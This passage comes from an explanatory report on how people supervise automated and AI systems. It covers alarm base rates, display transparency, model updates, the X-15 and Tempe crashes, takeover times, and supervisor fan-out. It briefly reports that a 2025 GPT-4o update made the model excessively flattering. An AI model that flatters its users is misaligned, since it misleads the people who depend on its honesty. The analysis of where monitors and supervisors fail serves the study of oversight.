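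### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for acting

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a supervisor gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. In signal detection theory, if the signal is a harmful action, flagging it is a hit and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of harmful actions the supervisor flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless actions she flags.

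These rates depend on two different things. Sensitivity is the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The usual measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. The threshold is the amount of evidence the supervisor requires before she acts. If she lowers it, she catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones. To catch more without extra false alarms, she needs greater sensitivity, which means better information or more skill in using it.

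The same measures apply to an automatic alarm. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an AI agent's actions is harmful, and that an alarm catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the alarm flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1.8 percent. In general, if b is the base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

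bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

Even if all 100 harmful actions set off alarms, less than 2 percent of alarms would be real, because so many harmless actions would still set off false ones. For half the alarms to be real at the original hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent.

The developer could raise the alarm's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the alarm would then miss more harmful actions. The alarm has a d′ of about 2.9. If the evidence for harmful and harmless actions follows two normal curves of equal width, a threshold that cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent also cuts the hit rate to about 43 percent. About 30 percent of the alarms would then be real, but the alarm would miss 57 of the 100 harmful actions.

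With the original settings, a supervisor has good reason to doubt any alarm. The chance that the first 50 she investigates are all false is about 41 percent, so she may well conclude the alarm is broken. She may also have no time to investigate. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the alarm goes off about 508 times, and spending two minutes on each check would take 17 hours. About nine of those alarms would be real. If she ignored them all, she would be right more than 98 percent of the time, but she would let every harmful action through.

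There are about 56 false alarms for every real one, so halting the agent at every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by one justified halt outweighs the disruption from about 56 needless ones. That is clearly true if the agent may be deleting a company's only backups, and probably false if it may be misnaming a file. The supervisor could decide more easily if the alarm also indicated how serious the possible harm was.

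How supervisors react to such odds is partly a guess, but pilots have been reluctant to rely on a doubtful signal. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice in flight that displayed its current confidence. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice. This advice was correct on 25 percent of trials, so the strategy was usually right but also discarded the good advice. If pilots dismiss a signal that is right 25 percent of the time, a supervisor will probably dismiss one that is right less than 2 percent of the time. The comparison is loose, since the pilots were judging advice and not responding to alarms.

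The alarm is still informative. A flagged action is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and only about 1 in 9,500 unflagged actions is harmful. The alarm is better used to select actions for a closer check than to stop them outright. If that check were as accurate as the alarm and made its errors independently, stopping only the actions that both flag would catch 81 of the 100 harmful actions, and about a quarter of the stops would be justified. A supervisor who bases her check on the same data as the alarm will not achieve this, because she will tend to make the same mistakes.

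Alarms with more than two levels may also help. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better with "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high" than with only "ok" and "too high". They also cite experiments on a simple visual task in which graded information about an aid's certainty made no difference.

### Experiments with more transparent displays

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 experimental studies. Agent transparency tended to be beneficial, but the results varied by task and type of agent.

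Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) reports one of the more favourable results for giving supervisors more information. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles by giving orders through a computer. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan, and the student chose one. Each student worked through three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. One display gave only basic information about the plans, one added the agent's reasoning, and one added both reasoning and predictions, including uncertainty. With the fullest display, students performed best and were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

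That design could not separate the value of predictions from that of knowing how uncertain they were. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and showed uncertainty separately. Students again performed best when they saw everything.

In one experiment, participants watched for threats while using one of four displays to keep track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. When the display showed predictions as well as the robot's state and reasons, participants better understood why it acted and were better able to foresee what it would do. Also showing uncertainty, as coloured halos around symbols, brought no further benefit. The choice of display made no difference to how well participants perceived the robot's current state, which all four showed.

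More detail made people perform worse in two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that suggested new routes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. One group was told only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and the report's age. In the first experiment, where participants knew little about the alternative route, the second group chose better routes and was less likely to accept suggestions uncritically than the first. Adding the report's age removed this advantage. An hour-old report of fog is ambiguous, since the fog may have lifted or thickened, and participants who faced this ambiguity reported more trust in RoboLeader but performed worse.

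In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons were less useful. The reasons harmed people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. People who can already judge both routes need the agent's reasons less, and may rely on them instead of judging for themselves.

Professional navigators had better situation awareness when a display showed them more about what an autonomous ship's collision avoidance system was doing. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations with four levels of this transparency. To design the display, van de Merwe analysed the work of 11 navigators through observation and interviews, then held workshops with five, as described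 in the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The navigators in the experiment needed longer to understand a situation when the display included the system's reasoning, and a few extra seconds might matter in a close encounter.

The drawbacks of more information differed between experiments. The table also includes an earlier study by Helldin and colleagues, in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly.

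| Experiment | Effect on workload | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, unmanned vehicles | No increase | No slowing |
| Stowers and colleagues, repeat of that experiment | No increase | Slower |
| Helldin and colleagues, target classification | Higher | Slower |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, autonomous ships | No change | Slower when reasoning was shown |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, unmanned vehicles | Lower | Faster correct decisions |

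Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment is the most informative about whether transparency helps people catch errors. In each of 200 missions, software recommended which of two unmanned vehicles to send, and 131 students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The recommendation was wrong in a quarter of the missions. For 100 missions, the display showed the weight given to each criterion, such as fuel use or time to arrive. For the other 100, it also showed which factors the software had considered and how it had calculated each score, so a careful student could see, for example, that the software had left out the effect of rain.

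The fuller display made students much better at accepting correct recommendations, but no better at rejecting incorrect ones. Their overall sensitivity rose, and so did their bias towards agreeing. This made them more accurate, but a supervisor whose job is to stop rare harmful actions needs to get better at rejecting incorrect recommendations. Mercado and colleagues found that transparency helped people do this, but other experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues cite agree with their own result. In one of these, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent displays rejected fewer bad recommendations.

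The errors were visible on the screen, but students may not have looked closely enough or known what to make of them. The errors were deliberately hard to interpret, because in a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the software had made an error that did not change the result. An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues suggests that expectations also matter. Transparency helped people reject bad advice when they knew the software was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Accurate information about where a system tends to fail may therefore prompt people to use the rest of the display.

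Telling students how confident the software was did not have this effect. About half of them saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which the training had explained as 90 and 60 percent. They rejected more bad advice when confidence was lower, but also more good advice, and overall they did no better than students without the information. The labels changed how willing they were to agree but did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. The experimenters had made sure that the labels matched the software's reliability, which nobody can guarantee for a learned system in unfamiliar conditions.

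Richard and colleagues call the evidence on transparency "promising but incomplete". It is least complete for machines that carry out a whole task. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments on the control of nuclear power plants. In two, transparency about automation of individual components improved people's performance. In the other, the automation took over the plant's operating procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear. An AI agent that works through a task in many steps is more like the automated procedures than a single component or a recommendation that someone can accept or reject.

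## How can a supervisor keep up with a system that changes?

A supervisor who cannot check everything a system does relies on her mental model of it to decide what to check. If the system changes, she may keep trusting it where it has become unreliable, and her screen may not show the change.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with what users have learned about a system. A workshop version of their paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system's predictions of hospital readmission to decide which patients get a place in a costly support programme. The system is 95 percent accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate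 but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts its wrong advice because she has stopped checking predictions for that group.

### An update that made the team worse

To test whether this happens, Bansal and colleagues hired people online to play a game with an AI partner called Marvin. Players labelled box-like objects as defective or not. The correct labels were random, so players could not become good at the task itself, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong. For example, Marvin might fail on every blue square and be right about everything else.

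For each object, a player could accept Marvin's label or get a perfect answer and earn nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so always accepting would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to work out where Marvin failed.

Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. Some players got an update that kept the same pattern of errors. Others got a compatible update, which removed errors and added none, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. These players did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80 percent, because they had to learn the new pattern. Compatible updates improved results.

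The update could cost a player much more than it could earn her. A player who knows about the blue squares accepts 80 of every 100 labels and earns $3.20. In the worst case, Marvin's 15 errors after the update all fall on other objects. If she keeps to her old habit, she then accepts 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents, which is $3 less than before. Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $3.40, a gain of 20 cents.

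Players saw the result of every decision at once, so they could tell from their losses that something had changed. The doctor would have to wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back. A real supervisor would therefore probably work with an outdated mental model for longer than the players did. The game used artificial objects, so it is little help in estimating how large the losses would be in a hospital.

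An incompatible update does the most harm when the supervisor was good at correcting the old system's errors. Suppose the old readmission system was wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients and the doctor corrected 40 of those errors, leaving 10. The new version is wrong about only 20 patients, but all 20 are elderly and she accepts the system's prediction for each of them, so wrong decisions double from 10 to 20. If she had never corrected anything, the same update would have cut wrong decisions from 50 to 20.

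### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of a new version h₂ with an old version h₁ as

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. A narrower standard, local compatibility, considers only the cases where a particular user trusted the old version and it was right. An update meets this standard if the new version is also right in all of those cases.

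The narrower standard matters because the overall score can be misleading for accurate systems. In the readmission example, the old version got 950 of 1,000 patients right. Even if all 20 of the new version's errors are on patients the old version got right, both versions are right on 930 patients, and the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. Despite this high score, the doctor would be wrong to trust the new version on elderly patients. A developer who reports the score should therefore also report where the new errors are.

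Ordinary training can produce much lower scores. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. With more data, every classifier got better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The classifier with the lowest score, which predicted deaths, was wrong about 60 percent of the patients its predecessor had got right. Two hundred examples is a very small training set, so successive versions of a mature product would probably differ less.

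The cause is that the usual training objective penalises an error equally whether or not the previous version made it. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = L + λD.

Here L is the ordinary loss over all cases, and D is the loss counted only on cases the old version got right. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, compatibility at first improves with little drop in accuracy, but beyond a certain point each further gain lowers accuracy considerably more. A developer can therefore usually avoid some of the new errors without losing much accuracy, but seldom all of them. Training the new version to imitate the old one's confidence worked less well, because that confidence was often unreliable.

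*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the penalty to individual users. The benefit varied widely between users, and the approach assumes a developer can maintain different versions for different people.

### Change without an update

The change in the 2019 experiments happened at a definite moment, but an AI agent that keeps notes may change without one. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military and other systems, warn that the agent's test results can then go out of date without notice. A commander may have a complete and honest test report that no longer supports any conclusion about the agent as it is now.

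Richard and colleagues argue that changes in an agent's behaviour erode a supervisor's mental model of it, and that she can judge how far to rely on the agent only against a defined baseline of performance. Their paper reviews testing methods without any experiment on supervisors, and it leaves open how quickly people notice such changes.

A system that stays the same can also become less accurate when the world around it changes, as a readmission model may after its hospital opens a new ward. This decline is usually called model drift. A supervisor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of spotting it, so Gaube and colleagues leave it to systemic oversight.

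### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the US Air Force pilot Michael Adams died when his X-15 rocket aircraft broke up over California. His aircraft was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only loss of a crew in an aerospace vehicle with such a system.

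The MH-96 adapted its gain, which determines how far the tail surfaces move to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. The surfaces have little effect in thin air and need a high gain, but the same gain would make the aircraft unstable in dense air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until its control loop began to oscillate, then kept the oscillation below a set size. Engineers wrote this rule, so the MH-96 did not learn as a neural network does, but its settings changed during flight without any action by the pilot.

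The method relied on recognising one particular oscillation. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could resemble it, and the controller would then lower the gain unnecessarily. Very large signals could hide the oscillation. The gain would then rise too far, and the control surfaces would swing back and forth as fast as their motors allowed, which engineers call a limit cycle.

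Pilots could not detect much of this from the cockpit. The controller was designed to make the aircraft respond the same way in all conditions, and pilots could not normally feel that the gain was too low. NASA found that they generally did not notice failures of electronic components either, because backup circuits and changes in gain compensated for them. Thompson and Welsh add that the aircraft felt completely solid until the moment it went out of control. They attribute this mainly to the stick commanding a rate of rotation instead of a position of the tail surfaces, a feature separate from adaptation.

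Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported two malfunction lights and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. During a planned manoeuvre, the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. Near the top of the climb, Adams switched to a manual stick for the small rockets that turned the aircraft in thin air, while ground control told him he was looking "real good".

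Three minutes and 54 seconds after launch, Adams reported that he was in a spin. Two seconds later, ground control asked about his experiment and camera. He came out of the spin into an upside-down dive, and the MH-96 entered a limit cycle. Seventeen seconds after that, the aircraft began to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that the loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh also found that the disturbance repeatedly drove the gain too low and slowed its recovery. Investigators agree less about what mattered most between the disturbance and those loads.

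Barshi and colleagues mainly blame the design of the aircraft's systems and ground control for failing to alert Adams when signs of trouble appeared. Telemetry was erratic, altitude and speed readings disagreed with radar, and a colleague had told controllers that the pilot was having a control problem. If they had aborted the mission, the flight would very likely have been recoverable. Adams also had an attitude instrument with two modes, and his responses suggest that he read it as if it were in the other mode. He apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

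Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more emphasis on the controller's role. They simulated the aircraft and represented the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and entered a limit cycle because the MH-96's gains could not compensate for such a large change. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault, and Dydek and colleagues claim that this controller would have made every X-15 flight safe.

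The simulation shows that inadequate adaptation could have produced most of the accident. It is weaker evidence that inadequate adaptation did so, because the 80 percent figure was an assumption and the simulation could not reproduce the excessive manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) describe their later analysis as a study of "how and what if" scenarios, which is fairer than the claim about every flight.

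The accident board suspected that Adams had vertigo and, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, recommended screening future X-15 pilots for it. But Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments. The board also recommended a heading indicator in the control room, which is useful whether or not Adams had vertigo, because the controllers had been reassuring him without one.

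### How long it takes to notice a change

The disturbance on the X-15 showed up in the telemetry within a second, but a change in a system's error rate may take months to detect. Suppose an AI agent processes 400 invoices a day and gets 1 percent wrong, and its error rate then rises to 2 percent. A supervisor checks a random sample against answers she knows to be right. She wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation for the number of cases she needs is

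n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, n is about 790. She would expect about 8 errors in a sample of that size at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and she would raise the alarm at around 13.

If she can work out the right answer for ten invoices a day, this takes 79 days. By then the agent has processed 31,600 invoices and got about 632 wrong, twice as many as it would have at the old rate. Testing every evening instead of once at the end would find some changes sooner, but it would also make a false alarm more likely unless she raised the threshold.

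Larger changes are easier to find. Detecting a rise from 1 to 5 percent takes only about 80 cases. A small overall change is also easier to find if it is concentrated in one place. Suppose all the extra errors are on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a tenth of the total. The error rate on those invoices has then risen from 1 to 11 percent, which a sample of fewer than 30 would be enough to detect. But the supervisor would need some reason to look there, and if she searched 50 categories like this one, she should expect a few false alarms.

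The supervisor also has few known right answers to check the system against. In the readmission example, the system predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, so nobody can check today's predictions for a month. Even then, if a patient joined the support programme and stayed well, the programme may have prevented a readmission or the system may have wrongly predicted one.

### What developers and organisations can do

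A developer who announces a new version should say which behaviour has changed. A notice telling the doctor to check advice on patients over 75 would help her, but one saying that accuracy has risen by three points would not. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical. Developers may release updates too often for experts to retrain each time, an update may change behaviour in many unrelated ways, and the differences are often impossible to summarise in terms a person can use. They consider notices a complement to compatible updates, which leave less to explain.

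Before releasing a new version, the developer can run it and the old version on past cases whose answers are known. This immediately shows every test case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, so it is much faster than waiting for errors in use. An organisation can add the cases its own supervisors have learned to trust the system with. However, these tests cannot show how the new version will handle situations that have not come up yet. An agent that changes through stored notes must also be retested when its notes change, even if the model stays the same.

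In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first. In the invoice example, a trial on 5 percent of invoices would cover 20 a day. Even if somebody checked all of them, detecting a doubled error rate would take almost six weeks, so a trial lasting a few days would reveal only dramatic failures.

A test may also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. By OpenAI's account, its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It began to withdraw the update three days after release.

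Such a rollback is only possible if the developer has kept the old version. With an agent, the organisation also needs a copy of the old notes, because otherwise the restored model will still read whatever the agent wrote in the meantime. Rolling back doesn't undo payments the agent has already made, and it is another change that supervisors need to know about.

The most reliable way to keep a supervisor's mental model accurate is to limit what can change in the system. An organisation might let an agent store customers' addresses but not new rules about which invoices to approve. The X-15 controllers had a limit of this kind. According to Thompson and Welsh, the aircraft handled acceptably even at the lowest gain the system could choose. This protected pilots against a gain that was too low for the conditions, but not against the limit cycle caused by too high a gain.

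Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence should also expire under defined conditions, and that a named person should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Testers would remeasure the agent's performance while it is in service and monitor it for shifts in its goals. The organisation would therefore have to keep deciding whether to use the agent. For the invoice agent, test results might expire after three months, or as soon as the agent has stored a certain number of new notes.

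### Rules for systems that change

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Applied literally, this rule could be unworkable for a system that keeps learning, so Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe these planned changes, so the organisation using the system should know what may change, though it will not necessarily know when a change has happened.

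Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. For instance, if a hospital retrained its readmission system on decisions the system had influenced, an early error could reinforce itself. The postponement of Article 14 also covers these provisions. It is unclear whether an agent with a fixed model that only stores notes "continues to learn" in the Act's sense.

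The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Since the law changed in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

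The manufacturer of a tool that finds bleeding on head scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would allow the manufacturer to release a retrained version only if it still detected at least 95 percent of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to update the labelling as the device changes.

Both sets of rules suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test. An agent that writes its own notes changes in ways that nobody listed beforehand, so a plan could at most restrict the kinds of notes the agent may keep. Even a foreseeable change can satisfy a plan and still mislead a supervisor. The retrained tool might detect 96 percent of bleeds where the old one detected 95, but miss small bleeds near the skull that radiologists had learned to rely on it to find. The plan would prevent this only if it set a separate limit on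 new errors.

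## How much time does an intervention take, and how many systems can one person supervise?

A supervisor may know exactly where a system tends to fail and still step in too late. She has to notice the trouble, understand it, decide what to do and act, and together these must take less time than remains before the harm becomes irreversible:

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < T.

Here t₁ to t₄ are the times the supervisor needs for the four tasks, and T runs from the first sign of trouble to the point where nobody can prevent or undo the harm. The time to act includes the machine's response time, such as the seconds a car takes to stop after someone presses the brake. T is small for the fast machines that worried Wiener.

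### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo with its own driving system, which did all the driving on routes the company had already mapped. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

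| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Gets no alert |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Gets no alert |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Gets no alert |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Gets no alert |
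| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Gets no alert |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Plans a gradual slowdown | Hears an alert |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds without correctly predicting where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

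Uber added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take control. But the system gave no signal when the pause began, so the operator could use that second only if she had already seen the danger. After the pause, the system was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether.

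An alert at the start of the pause, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late for the operator to stop the car. With the hardest braking the road allowed, a car travelling at 44 mph needed about 70 feet to stop, and at that speed it covered 70 feet in 1.1 seconds. She would have had a tenth of a second to notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and move her foot. Braking later could still have made the impact less severe, but about 19 minutes earlier she had taken three seconds to resume control when the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

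The operator could have seen the danger sooner by watching the road. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the streetlights were bright enough to show the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This estimate seems cautious because it apparently subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop, although a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed.

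The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. The system's repeated changes of classification could have triggered an alert three seconds or more before impact. Such an alert would also have gone off for many harmless objects, but without it the operator could notice the danger in time only by watching the road.

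### How long drivers take to resume control

Some of what lengthened the operator's response in Tempe also slows drivers in experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. Drivers took over faster on average when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car requested it by sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request was only visual or there was none. Age had no consistent effect.

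*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025) reports from the same analysis that drivers who have more time generally take longer to resume control and perform better. They presumably use some of the extra time to look around. A short takeover time measured in an emergency therefore does not show that the driver had enough time, or how much warning drivers need.

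Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary more when the mean is longer. In their lecture slides on the analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individuals may take much longer than the mean. If drivers need 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their times follow a typical skewed curve (a lognormal distribution), about one in eleven will be too late when the car gives them 5 seconds.

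A driver can grab the wheel by reflex without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore separates reflexive reactions from the takeover itself, which demands more thought. In one experiment it cites, drivers with poorer situation awareness were slower to press a button to request control. In another, better situation awareness was not always associated with a faster takeover, especially in complex situations.

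Some studies found that better situation awareness did not make takeovers smoother or safer. In one, by Agrawal and Peeta, mental stress made takeovers worse, but drivers' awareness beforehand had no significant effect. This may be because drivers in such experiments often need only to brake or steer around an obstacle, which requires little understanding. The choice is more complicated for a supervisor who has stopped an AI agent halfway through reorganising a server. She may take less than a second to press the stop button, then need an hour to find out which changes to undo.

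### Fan-out

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more vehicles. Many companies want to go further and have each person supervise several machines.

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood, who studied the control of multiple robots, called the number of systems one person can serve the fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. The formula is

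fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a delivery robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can attend to five other robots while it works. The fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can supervise, is therefore 10/2 + 1 = 6.

Interaction time has to include the time the supervisor takes to work out what each robot is doing and what has gone wrong. If this adds a minute to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 10/3 + 1, or about 4.

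The formula also assumes that the robots take turns. If all six need help at once, the last one waits 10 minutes. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 10 and 2 minutes (following exponential distributions), standard queueing theory predicts that a robot waits almost 3 minutes on average for the supervisor. On average, about two of the six robots are stopped at any moment, one being helped and one waiting. Six is therefore an upper limit under ideal conditions, and a company that staffs its control room by the formula should expect delays on ordinary days.

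### Why a busy supervisor falls behind

Delays grow sharply as a supervisor approaches full capacity. Suppose that requests arrive at random and that she handles them in order, taking one minute on average but sometimes much more or less. If she can handle c requests an hour and r arrive, the average time from request to completion, in minutes, is

60 / (c − r).

If a supervisor can handle 60 requests an hour and 50 arrive, a request takes an average of 60/10, or 6 minutes, from arrival to completion, even though the work itself takes only one minute. At 57 requests an hour, the average is 60/3, or 20 minutes, so a 14 percent increase in requests more than triples the delay. At 60 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing while that rate lasts.

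At 50 requests an hour, this supervisor is idle for ten minutes of every hour on average. She still falls behind when several requests arrive together, because she can't save her idle minutes for later. A manager who looks only at her workload might miss these delays.

Sharing a queue helps with this kind of bad luck. If ten supervisors take requests from one queue that receives 500 an hour, each has the same workload as before, but the average time to completion falls to about 1.3 minutes, because when one supervisor has a difficult case, the others can handle the requests that arrive in the meantime.

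A shared queue gives little protection against a surge that affects every system at once. If requests to the single supervisor jump to 120 an hour, about 60 are waiting after the first hour, and a new one takes about an hour to reach the front. Even if the rate then returns to 50, she handles only ten more requests an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes about six hours to clear.

### The San Francisco power cut

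On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, and driverless Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a team of remote staff responds to requests that a car sends in certain situations.

Waymo explained the jams three days later in a statement that the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith quotes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. That Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot calculate how far demand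 exceeded capacity without knowing how many requests came in and how many staff were on duty.

Before the statement appeared, Smith had suggested other possible causes. The cars might have lost contact with the staff, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut did disrupt cellular networks. The cars might have rejected every suggestion the staff could make. Or Waymo might have sorted and assigned the requests badly. The statement confirms a backlog, but better sorting might still have shortened it. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival can then waste time, because a car cleared to go cannot move until someone deals with the car in front.

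Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Automated cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. This is reasonable when one car meets a dark traffic signal, but it caused trouble when hundreds of similar situations occurred at the same time.

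The fan-out formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that each system needs help independently of the others. In a power cut, every car has the same reason to request help. The same is true of AI agents that use the same model or depend on the same website. A company that sets the number of supervisors from average demand on normal days will have too few when a common cause affects the whole fleet, which may also be when mistakes do the most harm.

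### Fleets of AI agents

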